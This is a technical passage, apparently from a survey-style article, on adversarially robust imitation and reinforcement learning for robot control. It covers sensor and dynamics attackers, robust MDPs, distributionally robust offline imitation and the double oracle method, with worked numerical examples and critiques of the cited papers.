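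A fork in the road shows how large the difference can be. The expert takes a gravel road, where no policy in $\Pi$ can match its actions, instead of a paved road, where every policy in $\Pi$ matches the actions the expert would take there. An episode lasts 100 steps, the loss is 1 for each wrong action, and the attacker does nothing. A learner that follows the expert onto the gravel makes 99 errors, while one that takes the paved road makes a single error, at the fork, so the value of the game is 1.

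Suppose the first learner takes the gravel road, so its data contain the fork and 99 gravel states. Every policy is wrong on the gravel, and the paved policy is also wrong at the fork, so the gravel policy has a loss of 99 on these data and the paved policy has a loss of 100. Retraining therefore keeps the gravel policy in this round and all later ones. The regret is zero and $\varepsilon_a$ is 99. The theorem holds, but it guarantees only an error of 99, when the learner could achieve an error of 1.

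Starting on the paved road helps only briefly. The data then contain one error, at the fork, which turning onto the gravel would have avoided. The next learner therefore turns onto the gravel and stays there. The first policy is the best of the run, which is another reason to keep the old policies instead of deploying the last.

The example involves no attack, so DAgger has the same weakness. An attacker can make this weakness worse by steering the learner towards states that $\Pi$ handles badly. These states then dominate the training data.

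### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested ARIL on several tasks from the DM Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems. They report that it was more robust to both sensory and physical attacks than other imitation-learning methods.

DART is a natural comparison for ARIL because it collects demonstrations with random noise in place of an attacker. It adds the noise to the expert's actions, so the expert drifts slightly off course and has to correct itself. The data then include recoveries, which are missing from perfect demonstrations. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes the effect as a reduction in covariate shift, the mismatch between the states in the data and those the learner will encounter. Unlike DAgger, DART doesn't need the expert to label states that the learner has reached.

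However, DART adds noise to actions, not observations. The learner still sees the true state at every training step, so it isn't prepared for false observations.

DART should do better against physical attacks, since its data include recoveries from disturbances. But a physical attacker can set joint angles and speeds separately, in combinations that no movement would produce, so DART's noisy actions cannot reach those states.

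The weight ARIL's advantage deserves depends partly on how much results vary with the random seed. Training runs in tasks of this kind can differ a good deal, so one lucky run can distort an average over a few tasks. The defended policy's return without an attack also matters, because attacks may be rare, while any permanent reduction in performance from the defence would affect users every day.

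A fair comparison also has to count expert queries. The expert labels the states in step 3 and must also supply an action at every step of the attacker's training, because the attacker's reward is the disagreement with the expert. If the attacker needs a million steps in each of ten rounds, the expert must answer ten million queries, which rules out a human expert. DART and GAIL use only demonstrations, so an advantage over them may come partly from having far more information about the expert. A comparison with DAgger on an equal number of labels would show how much the attacker contributes.

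The choice of test attackers matters most. A defence that withstands one-step attacks such as FGSM may still fail against a learned attacker, and one that withstands the attackers it was trained against may fail against new ones. There seems to be no independent replication or extension of ARIL. Three years after ARIL, Kalra and colleagues still called the vulnerability of imitation learning underexplored.

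### How much fresh attackers can reveal

Reward-based learning has been tested against fresh attackers on a large scale. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained agents with six defences and tested each against 2,328 learned attackers. Earlier work had used between 30 and about 200. The attackers differ in training settings, such as learning rates, or in random seeds. The table gives the average reward under the strongest attacker for three of the defences.

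| Task | ATLA, no attack | ATLA, strongest attack | Smoothing, strongest attack | Andam and colleagues' method, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,401 | 343 | 3,796 | 4,111 |
| Hopper | 3,261 | 869 | 1,129 | 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 6,132 | 222 | 401 | 2,155 |

The ATLA paper reported 2,170 for HalfCheetah and 2,213 for Walker2d under its own strongest attacks. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Andam and colleagues, who rewrote the algorithms, used a newer version of the simulator and tested ATLA without memory or smoothing. Still, the drop from over 6,000 to 222 on Walker2d would be surprising if the policy had trained against a near-optimal attacker.

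For each of the six defences, they also took the strongest 5% of 432 attacker settings, and these groups overlapped very little. An attacker tuned against one defence is therefore a poor test of another. If a researcher tests a defended policy with an attacker tuned on an undefended one, the defence will look better than it is.

A poorly trained attacker affects the theorem as well as the tests. ARIL trains one attacker per round, typically with the same settings each time. As the learner changes, those settings may stop working. If they do, $\varepsilon_{rl}$ grows, but the training records don't show it, because the measured imitation error falls whether the learner improves or the attacker gets worse.

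Averages over attackers can hide the problem too. Andam and colleagues show an agent that ranks first by mean and median reward over 432 attackers but fails catastrophically against a few of them. For a guarantee that covers every attack in $F$, only the strongest attacker found is relevant, and it gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst case can be.

Such testing took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task for the six defences, or nearly 1,400 for each. Training took less computation. On HalfCheetah, ATLA took 2.1 times as long to train as plain PPO, and a variant in which the attacker first picks a harmful action and then searches for an observation that causes it took 3.9 times as long. Andam and colleagues propose a method that trains no attacker. It computes limits on how far an attack could shift the policy's action probabilities, then reweights ordinary runs to estimate the return under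 the worst shift. It did best in their tests, but its reward on Hopper without an attack was 2,600, against 3,261 for ATLA.

### Attacks too strong or too weak to train against

An attack budget that is right at the end of training may be wrong at the start. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues address this problem in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If attacks are too strong, the agent never succeeds and has no useful reward to learn from, while attacks that are too weak don't teach it to be robust. The right strength also depends on where the agent is. An agent in an open field can cope with a badly corrupted sensor, but the same corruption makes a narrow bridge impossible to cross, however long the agent trains.

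Their solution is to limit the harm done in each state instead of the size of the change. Let $Q_{\text{clean}}$ be the best achievable future reward without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable under the strongest attack. An attack is allowed if a policy adapted to it could still earn at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}}\big).$$

With values of 100 and 20 and $\alpha = 0.6$, the agent must still be able to achieve a value of 68 under the attack. This permits a large change in the open field but only a small one on the bridge. The optimal values are unknown in realistic tasks, so a network estimates the reward for each attack strength, based on a slowly updated copy of the agent. The algorithm finds the greatest strength that passes the test and uses it to set the scale of the random draw for the actual strength.

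They fine-tuned a trained HalfCheetah agent in this way and compared it with agents that had faced attacks of constant strength. Each of those agents was robust near the strength it had trained on and much less robust at other strengths. Drawing the strength at random from a fixed range gave broader protection, and the adaptive method with $\alpha = 0.6$ did even better at every strength tested, including no attack. The evidence is thin. It covers one task with three seeds, and the main comparison uses a gradient attack on the agent's value estimate rather than a newly trained attacker.

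The argument only partly applies to ARIL. The learner always gets a learning signal, because the expert labels every state, even when the learner fails completely. And with a robust expert, no attack in $F$ makes perfect imitation impossible. But a strong attacker can still make the data less useful. If it knocks a walking robot over in the first second, most of the recorded states show a robot on the ground, and the next learner learns little about walking from their labels.

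One way to avoid this is to start with weak attacks and gradually strengthen them. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) raises $\varepsilon$ in steps for drones that must avoid one another. It keeps the distribution of errors in the agent's reward predictions similar from one step to the next, so that the agent can adapt to each increase.

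However, increasing attacks on a fixed schedule can make the agent worse at its ordinary task. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compares a steady increase in attack frequency with a schedule that reacts to the agent's performance, with the same average amount of attack in both. Under the steady increase, the agent adapted too closely to the attacks and its ordinary performance fell. The reactive schedule largely avoided this. ARIL keeps all earlier data, which may offer similar protection if the first rounds include clean demonstrations, but their share of the data shrinks with every round of attack.

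## Attackers that choose the dynamics

An attacker can change the effects of the learner's actions without touching the sensors or the state. For example, it can make the floor slippery, add weight to an arm or weaken a motor. In this version of the game, the attacker picks the transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ from a permitted set. Robots face such changes even without an attacker, because simulators are inexact and parts wear out. Most of the work therefore uses the attacker to model uncertainty about the true dynamics. A policy does at least as well under the true dynamics as under the worst dynamics in the set, provided the set contains the true ones.

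### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible transition rules in place of a single rule, and the value of a policy is its return under the worst of them. The set is usually rectangular, meaning that the attacker picks the distribution of the next state separately for each state and action, and no choice restricts another. One can then solve the problem backwards, as in an ordinary decision process:

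$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{T_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} T_{s,a}(s')\, V(s') \Big].$$

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. If the attacker may move 0.05 of the probability, it shifts that amount to the bad state, and the expected value falls from 9 to 8.5.

Rectangular sets are pessimistic because they let the attacker choose the dynamics separately in each state. For example, a real floor has one coefficient of friction, but the attacker can make it slippery when the robot turns and rough when the robot needs to slide.

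Pinto and colleagues brought a similar idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2017 with robust adversarial reinforcement learning. A second network applies forces to the robot's body, for example to the foot of a hopping robot, and receives the negative of the robot's reward. The two networks train in alternation, as in ATLA. The forces effectively change the dynamics, so the method needs a simulator that accepts them but no explicit set of transition probabilities. It also needs a reward, which an imitation learner doesn't have.

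### An expert in a different world

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers demonstrations that come from a different environment, as when someone demonstrates driving in one car and the learner has to drive another. The expert acts under dynamics $T^E$, and the learner trains and acts under $T^L$. The two environments are otherwise the same, including the reward, which only the expert knows. The learner cannot query the expert or visit its environment.

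Disagreement between actions is a poor payoff here, because the steering angle that keeps one car in its lane may take the other car out of it. The learner instead tries to match the expert's occupancy measure over states,

$$\omega^{\pi}_{T}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi, T).$$

Several policies may visit each state as often as the expert did. The standard method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, chooses the one whose actions are most random. Each state gets a Lagrange multiplier $\theta_s$, which rises if the learner visits the state less often than the expert did and falls if the learner visits it more often. These multipliers act as a reward function, and the learner's policy maximizes that reward plus a bonus for randomness.

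Matching states can fail badly when the dynamics differ. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step on a ledge and −1 per step forever after falling off. It can stand still or jump. The expert's ledge is wet, so standing still ends in a fall with probability 0.05 per step, while the learner's ledge is dry and safe. The expert always stands still. The learner knows only how often the expert was on the ledge, and the only way to match that is to jump off with probability 0.05 at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the learner earns 3.8, but it would earn 10 by standing still.

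Viano and colleagues bound this kind of loss. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy learned from an expert in the learner's own environment and $\pi_2$ the policy learned from the expert in the other one. Let $d$ be the largest value of $\sum_{s'} |T^L(s' \mid s,a) - T^E(s' \mid s,a)|$ over all states and actions. Then the returns of the two policies in the learner's environment satisfy

$$|G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}\, d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

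On the ledge, $d = 0.1$ because one outcome loses 0.05 of probability and the other gains it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the bound on the difference in return is 9, and the largest possible return is 10. Changing one probability by five percentage points might thus remove almost all of the return. If rewards can be as low as −1, returns can differ by up to 20. The bound reaches 20 at $d \approx 0.22$, so for larger $d$ it doesn't rule out any possible difference in return.

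The paper calls the bound tight, but its example doesn't show this. In that example the risk arises only at the first step, and the loss is $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.9 with the same numbers, which is a tenth of the bound. On the ledge the risk recurs at every step and the loss is 6.2. With $d = 0.01$ the loss on the ledge is 96% of the bound, so the bound does need the factor $(1-\gamma)^2$.

### An opponent that sometimes takes over

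To avoid this loss, Viano and colleagues treat the expert's dynamics as the learner's own dynamics disturbed by an attacker. The attacker picks from the set

$$\mathcal{T}^{\alpha} = \big\{\alpha T^L + (1-\alpha)\bar T \;:\; \bar T \text{ any transition rule}\big\}.$$

With probability $\alpha$ the world behaves as usual, and with probability $1-\alpha$ the attacker decides what happens next. With $\mathcal{H}$ for the entropy of the policy's action and $\omega^E$ for the expert's occupancy measure, the problem becomes

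$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\pi}\,\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}^{\alpha}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big] + \sum_s \theta_s\big(\omega^{\pi}_{T}(s) - \omega^E(s)\big).$$

The learner can't try out arbitrary rules $\bar T$, since it has access only to $T^L$. The attacker therefore becomes an opponent who uses the robot's own actions. At each step the player chooses $a$ and the opponent chooses $b$, and the next state follows

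$$T(s' \mid s, a, b) = \alpha\, T^L(s' \mid s, a) + (1-\alpha)\, T^L(s' \mid s, b).$$

This is a zero-sum Markov game in which both sides see the true state, so dynamic programming can solve it one state at a time. The two actions contribute separately to the future, which makes each step simple. With $\theta$ suitably scaled, the value of the game satisfies

$$V(s) = \theta_s + \log \sum_a \exp\big(\alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a]\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\gamma\, \min_b \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, b].$$

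The opponent takes the single worst action. The player, because of the entropy bonus, takes each action $a$ with probability proportional to its exponential term. The whole algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with some player, some opponent and some $\theta$.
2. Compute how often each state comes up under $T^L$ when the player acts with probability $\alpha$ and the opponent acts otherwise.
3. Lower $\theta_s$ where this exceeds the expert's frequency, and raise it where it falls short.
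4. Solve the game for the new $\theta$ and return to step 2 until the frequencies settle.
5. Discard the opponent and deploy the player alone.

On the ledge, an opponent with $1-\alpha = 0.05$ jumps whenever it gets control. These jumps account for all of the expert's falls, so the player has no reason to jump, and it earns the full 10 once the opponent is gone. If $1-\alpha$ is only 0.02, the opponent's jumps account for only some of the falls, so the player still jumps about 3% of the time and loses 4.3. Viano and colleagues also prove that setting $1-\alpha$ to $d/2$ removes the loss entirely in their own example.

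They have no such result for environments in general. Their bound for the robust method is $R_{\max}\,[\gamma d + 2(1-\alpha)]/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 19 for the ledge, compared with 9 without the opponent. The evidence for the method therefore comes from examples and experiments.

The opponent is also weaker than the attacker it replaces, because it can only cause what one of the robot's own actions could cause. For example, it can steer a car into a ditch but can't make a bridge collapse. A policy that performs well against the opponent may still fail under other dynamics in $\mathcal{T}^{\alpha}$.

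The set allows for an expert with worse luck than the learner but not for one with better luck. Viano and colleagues describe it as all dynamics within a distance of $2(1-\alpha)$ from $T^L$. This is right if $T^L$ is deterministic, but otherwise the set is smaller, because every outcome keeps at least $\alpha$ times its original probability. If the two ledges are swapped, so that the learner's is wet and the expert's is dry, the expert never falls, but no opponent with $\alpha > 0$ can reduce the probability of a fall to zero.

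### When no policy can match the expert

If the expert and the learner share an environment, at least one policy matches the expert's occupancy measure, namely the expert's own. With different dynamics there may be none. A matching policy must satisfy the flow equations

$$\omega^E(s') = (1-\gamma)\rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \omega^E(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\, T^L(s' \mid s, a) \quad \text{for every } s',$$

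where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, and its action probabilities must sum to 1 in each state. These equations are linear in $\pi(a \mid s)$. Viano and colleagues therefore apply the usual test for linear equations: a solution exists exactly when the matrix of coefficients has the same rank as that matrix with the right-hand side added as an extra column.

The rank test is necessary but not sufficient for a matching policy to exist, because it doesn't require probabilities to be nonnegative. On the swapped ledges, the equations have a solution in which the learner stands still with probability 1.053 and jumps with probability −0.053. The test accepts this solution, but no policy can have these probabilities. A linear program that includes the constraint $\pi(a \mid s) \ge 0$ would give the right answer. The flaw matters because the argument that the robust problem has a solution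 relies on the test. When no policy can match the expert's frequencies, the algorithm keeps adjusting $\theta$ without ever reaching them.

### Gridworld experiments

Viano and colleagues tested the method on five grids with four moves per cell. In four of them, each cell has its own reward. In the fifth, Objectworld, the reward depends on nearby coloured objects and is represented by a neural network. The reward is −2 within three cells of a blue object, 0 if a green object is also within two cells, and −1 elsewhere.

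Noise sends the robot to a random cell. The expert's noise was 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% and the learner's was 0, 5 or 10%, which makes 15 combinations per grid. On a large grid, the greatest mismatch corresponds to $d \approx 0.4$, which is far too large for the bound to be informative when $\gamma = 0.9$.

The standard method's return fell steadily as the difference between the expert's noise and the learner's grew. The robust method's return stayed much closer to that of a policy trained on the true reward. It was slightly lower than the standard method's in some cases where the expert had little noise, which Viano and colleagues attribute to robust training being conservative. Another likely cause is that the lopsided set excludes an expert with less noise than the learner.

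Their main comparison reports results for the best of four values of $\alpha$, from 0.8 to 0.95, so a user who has to pick one in advance should expect somewhat worse performance. Too small a value of $1-\alpha$ brings back the steady decline, while too large a value slightly lowers performance everywhere. If a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics is available, they recommend setting $1-\alpha$ to half the distance between that estimate and $T^L$. A version for continuous states and actions, which uses policy gradients instead of dynamic programming, also beat its non-robust counterpart in one simple environment with five random seeds.

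### From a simulator to the real robot

*Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead tests the learner in the expert's environment. The demonstrations come from the real environment, but the learner trains in an inexact simulator, and its policy must then work in the real environment without further training. The demonstrations again contain no actions, as when the expert appears only on video.

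The learner now matches the frequency of pairs of successive states $(s, s')$. The method builds on GAILfO, a variant of GAIL whose discriminator is trained to distinguish the expert's pairs from the learner's. The robust version adds the opponent, which acts in the learner's place with probability $1-\alpha$. The discriminator supplies the cost, the learner minimises it and the opponent maximises it. Here the permitted dynamics are by definition those that the opponent's actions can produce, so the conversion into a Markov game is exact. The limitation is now the assumption that the real world's dynamics belong to this narrower set.

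The experiments used robots simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The default settings represented the "real" world, and the training simulator had a different mass or joint friction. With a suitable $\alpha$, the robust policies transferred better than those of plain GAILfO. But finding a suitable $\alpha$ took some access to the "real" environment, so the method still needs some trials on the robot.

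### Worst-case dynamics from recorded data

These methods still need an environment to train in. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, do without one and use only recorded states and actions of an expert under the nominal dynamics $T^o$. Their objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \omega^{\pi^e}_{T}}\big[\ell\big(\pi(s), \pi^e(s)\big)\big].$$

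The attacker chooses the dynamics from a rectangular set $\mathcal{T}$, which lets it move up to $\varepsilon$ of the transition probability for each state and action. The data doesn't include the states the expert would visit under altered dynamics, so the method, BE-DROIL, has to infer the worst case from recordings made under the nominal dynamics.

The first step is to replace the transition rule with its effect, the discounted frequency $\omega(s, a, s')$ with which the expert is in $s$, takes $a$ and arrives in $s'$. If each transition probability changes by at most $\varepsilon$, these frequencies change by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total variation. The attacker can then choose any frequencies within that distance of the recorded ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.01 already gives a limit of 1, the largest total variation possible.

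Not every set of frequencies makes sense, because a robot can't leave a state more often than it enters it. The balance equation enforces this:

$$\sum_{s'} \omega(s,a,s') = \pi^e(a \mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{\tilde s, \tilde a} \omega(\tilde s, \tilde a, s)\Big].$$

The unknown $T$ doesn't appear in it. $T$ would appear if the frequencies covered only states and actions, so the method also tracks $s'$.

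Next, each recorded transition gets a weight $w$, the ratio of its altered frequency to its recorded one, so that a weighted average over the data stands in for an average over the altered world. The attacker now chooses weights, subject to the balance equation and a limit on how far the weighted frequencies stray from the recorded ones. An $f$-divergence measures this distance by averaging a convex function $f$ of the weights. With multipliers $Q(s,a)$ for the balance and $\tau$ for the distance, the best weights have a closed form:

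$$w = \max\Big(0,\; (f')^{-1}\big(e/\tau\big)\Big), \qquad e = \ell\big(\pi(s), \pi^e(s)\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi^e}\big[Q(s', a')\big] - Q(s, a).$$

Here $Q$ works like an estimate of future imitation loss, and a transition gets a large weight if it turned out worse for the learner than $Q$ predicted. Training alternates fitting $Q$ and $\tau$ with behaviour cloning on the weighted data. If a robot stumbled in 5 of 100 recorded steps and the learner imitates poorly after a stumble, the learner trains as though stumbles were more common.

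However, the weights cannot add a stumble if the robot never stumbled in the data. This is a serious restriction in a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo, where each state-action pair has only one possible next state. The balance equation then fixes all the frequencies, and an exact solution would leave the weights at 1. Any robustness to changed dynamics presumably comes from approximation, since a neural network for $Q$ enforces the balance only roughly across similar states.

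The method nevertheless did well in MuJoCo. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with plain behaviour cloning and DRBC, a 2023 method whose attacker can choose state frequencies that no real dynamics could produce. They changed gravity, joint stiffness, damping, friction or motor range, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Robot | Behaviour cloning | DRBC | BE-DROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Fell under moderate changes | Declined steadily | Declined only gradually |
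| Ant | Lost its gait | Declined moderately | Nearly constant |
| Walker2d | Often collapsed | Declined gradually | Declined mildly |
| HalfCheetah | Dropped sharply | Best under more damping and friction | Best under more stiffness |

BE-DROIL used one configuration, tuned on Ant, while DRBC had separate settings for each robot, so BE-DROIL's wins on Hopper and Walker2d are more convincing than its win on Ant. The tests used preset changes to the dynamics and did not search $\mathcal{T}$ for the worst case, so they measure robustness to wear and modelling error.

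### Robust task inference

BE-DROIL trains a new policy for every task. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) applies the same game to behaviour foundation models, which learn a family of policies in advance from exploratory data without rewards. A short vector $z$ selects a policy $\pi_z$. The model approximates how often $\pi_z$ will later visit each state as the product of two learned vectors, one for the current state and action and one for the future state. With this approximation, a reward function reduces to a vector $z$. Imitating an expert then means finding the $z$ whose policy best fits the demonstrations, a step called task inference.

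The robust version leaves the model alone and changes only this search:

$$\min_{z}\;\max_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \omega^{\pi^e}_{T}}\big[\ell\big(\pi_z(s), \pi^e(s)\big)\big].$$

The cheaper of two variants, RBFM-Light, drops the balance equation and lets the attacker shift up to $\eta = \gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the state frequencies in total variation. With $\ell_z(s)$ for the loss in state $s$ and $(x)_+ = \max(x, 0)$, the worst case needs only one extra parameter:

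$$\min_{\lambda}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell_z(s) - \lambda)_+\big] + \eta\,\big(\max_s \ell_z(s) - \lambda\big)_+ + \lambda\Big\}.$$

If the loss is 1 in a tenth of the recorded states and 0 in the rest, the ordinary average is 0.1. With $\eta = 0.2$, the minimum lies at $\lambda = 0$ and equals 0.3, the average loss after the attacker moves a fifth of the frequency from states with loss 0 to states with loss 1. The maximum covers only recorded states, so this variant can't add new ones either. The other variant, RBFM-Heavy, restores the balance equation and uses the weights of BE-DROIL.

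The tests covered a simulated walker, quadruped and cheetah, with four tasks for each. Every learner received four demonstrations per task, and the results are averages over 100 episodes for each of five seeds. When the researchers changed gravity, mass, friction or motor strength, in most settings ordinary task inference lost the most return, RBFM-Light lost less and RBFM-Heavy lost the least. The gap widened with the size of the change. Inference took about 1 minute for the ordinary method, 5 minutes for RBFM-Light and 10 minutes for RBFM-Heavy, compared with 5 hours 23 minutes for DRBC and 6 hours 10 minutes for BE-DROIL. These times exclude pretraining, which all tasks share.

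Both variants also earned more reward than DRBC and BE-DROIL on the walker with a heavier body, but this comparison favours them. The expert was a policy from a pretrained behaviour foundation model, so the family $\pi_z$ probably contained a close match, while the single-task methods had to learn one from four demonstrations. The comparison with ordinary task inference is fairer because both sides use the same family.

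The method also depends on good pretraining. With 100,000 recorded transitions the ranking was inconsistent, and a clear order appeared only with a million. The frequency limit for RBFM-Heavy was 0.8, which worked best on one quadruped task and was then used everywhere. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit corresponds to changes of 0.008 per transition, so the formal guarantee covers much smaller changes than those tested in the experiments.

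### Whose states the loss covers

Both offline objectives average the loss over $\omega^{\pi^e}_{T}$, the states that the expert would visit under the altered dynamics, whereas the imitation error $J$ averages over the states that the learner visits. The offline methods use the expert's states because their data show only where the expert's actions lead.

The difference disappears at zero loss, because a learner that agrees with the expert in every state the expert could reach never leaves those states. At any positive loss, the objective has the same weakness as behaviour cloning, since it counts a mistake on the expert's path but not the further errors that mistake causes.

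The attacker also gains nothing by making the learner's mistakes more harmful. If it removed the guard rail from a mountain road, a learner that sometimes drifts to the edge would go over. But the expert never touches the rail, so removing it changes none of the expert's states and adds nothing to the loss. The objective therefore protects against dynamics that take the expert to unfamiliar states, but not against the learner's own errors or dynamics that make those errors worse.

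It also takes the expert's policy $\pi^e$ as given. That policy worked under the nominal dynamics, but its actions may be wrong under much stronger gravity, and a perfect copy would then fail along with the expert. As with physical attacks on the state, test results should therefore include the expert's return.

### Certified bounds from control theory

Control theorists replace the trained attacker with a proof that covers every disturbance within stated limits. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) bounds the largest expected distance over time between the learner's state in the disturbed system and the expert's state in the undisturbed one. Because this distance is measured along the learner's own trajectory, it includes the compounding errors that the offline objectives miss. The triangle inequality splits it into a part due to imperfect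 imitation and a part due to disturbances. To reduce the first, the learner matches the expert's actions and their first derivatives with respect to the state, which limits how fast the two policies diverge away from the demonstrations. To reduce the second, an adaptive controller compares the predicted motion with the observed motion and cancels the difference. The bound on the first part shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$ with the number $n$ of demonstrations, while the bound on the second doesn't depend on $n$. The proof requires a known nominal model, known limits on the disturbances, and an expert under whose control any two trajectories converge exponentially. These conditions suit a drone in flight better than a hand that makes and breaks contact with objects. In a simulation with four state variables and 20 demonstrations, the adaptive controller kept the distance bounded under disturbances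 that made the learned policy unstable on its own.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, bring the min-max problem back into training. The attacker picks the worst distribution of states within a fixed Wasserstein distance of each state in the demonstrations. This distance measures how far probability has to move. The attacker can therefore use states that the expert never visited, which it could not do by reweighting recorded data. The expert's actions in those states are unknown, so the method extrapolates them from the nearest recorded action and its derivative. A second term in the loss penalises the learner for approaching unsafe regions. In simulation, a drone learned to fly in a circle from ten demonstrations. The adaptive controller alone kept it near the circle but let it enter the unsafe region, while the full method steered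 it around that region. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose the limit on the Wasserstein distance by trial, so the certified bound does not extend to this experiment.

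## Adversaries that stand in for the unknown expert or reward

The attackers described so far corrupt sensors, push the robot or change the dynamics. In some imitation games, the adversary instead represents something the learner doesn't know, such as how the expert would act in a new situation or which reward the expert was pursuing. It exists only during training, to keep the learner from relying on a guess that could be wrong.

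### The worst expert that fits the demonstrations

Chen, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*, let the adversary choose the expert. The demonstrations give the average total of certain features, such as the number of steps spent near an obstacle. The adversary may pick any policy $\check\pi$ that reproduces these averages. The set of such policies is $\Xi$, and the game is

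$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\check\pi \in \Xi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \ell(s_h, \check s_h)\right],$$

where $s_h$ is the learner's state and $\check s_h$ is the state of the adversary's candidate expert. The loss compares states instead of actions because the two may have different bodies. For example, a fast robot that can't climb may have to imitate a slow one that walks over barriers. Each moves under its own dynamics, and neither affects the other.

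Suppose an expert stops at one of five marks on a line, numbered 0 to 4, and the learner must also pick a mark, knowing only that the expert's average is 1. An adversary picks the expert's marks, subject to that average. If the loss is the distance between the two marks, the learner's best choice is 0, where its expected loss equals the expert's average mark, which is 1 whatever the adversary does. At mark 1, the adversary could raise the loss to 1.5 by stopping at 0 three quarters of the time and at 4 otherwise. But if the loss is the squared distance, mark 1 is best, with a worst-case loss of 3 compared with 4 at mark 0. The learner's best choice can therefore change with the loss even when the demonstrations are the same, which is why Chen and colleagues keep the loss separate from the model of the expert.

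The constraint on the averages ties the adversary's choices together. A Lagrange multiplier $w$ for each feature removes it:

$$\min_{w}\;\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\check\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \ell(s_h, \check s_h) + w\cdot\phi(\check s_h)\right] - w\cdot\bar\phi.$$

Here $\phi$ is the vector of features and $\bar\phi$ is their average total in the demonstrations. The adversary can now pick any policy, but each unit of a feature changes its payoff by that feature's weight in $w$. Training lowers the weight when the adversary's policy has more of the feature than the demonstrations do on average, and raises it when the policy has less. The conversion is exact because the expected loss is bilinear when both players mix over whole policies.

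Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about the game. One shows that the learner is consistent, meaning that it minimises the loss against the true expert if the features are so rich that only the true expert fits them. This follows almost directly from the assumption, but not every method is consistent. Maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations beat every alternative by a margin, can pick the wrong policy even with unlimited data.

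The other theorem covers generalisation. If the true expert lies in $\Xi$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, then the learner's true expected loss exceeds the value of the game with probability at most $\alpha$. This is because the adversary can pick any expert in $\Xi$, so a true expert in $\Xi$ can't be worse for the learner than the adversary's choice.

With finite data, the theorem's constraint needs some slack. An average over 100 demonstrations almost never equals the expert's true average exactly, so a set $\Xi$ defined by equality almost never contains the true expert. In the example with the marks, the learner could allow any average from 0.8 to 1.2. Its best choice is still mark 0, but the guaranteed loss rises from 1 to 1.2.

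### The double oracle method

Solving the game for a fixed $w$ means finding an equilibrium over all deterministic policies. There are far too many to list. A grid of 81 cells with four moves per cell has more than $10^{48}$, even if the policy ignores the time step. The double oracle method builds only a small part of the payoff matrix:

1. Start with a few policies for each player.
2. Solve this small game.
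3. Find the adversary's best response among all its policies, and add it if it raises the payoff.
4. Solve the enlarged game, find the learner's best response among all its policies, and add it if it lowers the payoff.
5. Repeat from step 2 until neither player can improve.

For the five marks and the plain distance, the right multiplier is $w = -1$. The payoff is then the distance, minus the expert's mark, plus 1:

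| Learner's mark | Expert at 0 | Expert at 1 | Expert at 2 | Expert at 3 | Expert at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **3** | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| **4** | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

Suppose both players start with only mark 2, which gives a payoff of −1. In round one, the adversary's best response is mark 0, which raises the payoff to 3. The learner's best response to that is also mark 0, which lowers the payoff to 1.

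In round two, both players choose between marks 0 and 2. In equilibrium, the learner stops at 0, the adversary picks each of its marks half the time, and the payoff is 1. Neither player can improve on this payoff by switching to another mark in the full table, so the method stops after using four of the table's 25 entries. The adversary's average mark is 1, as in the demonstrations, so $w$ needs no further adjustment.

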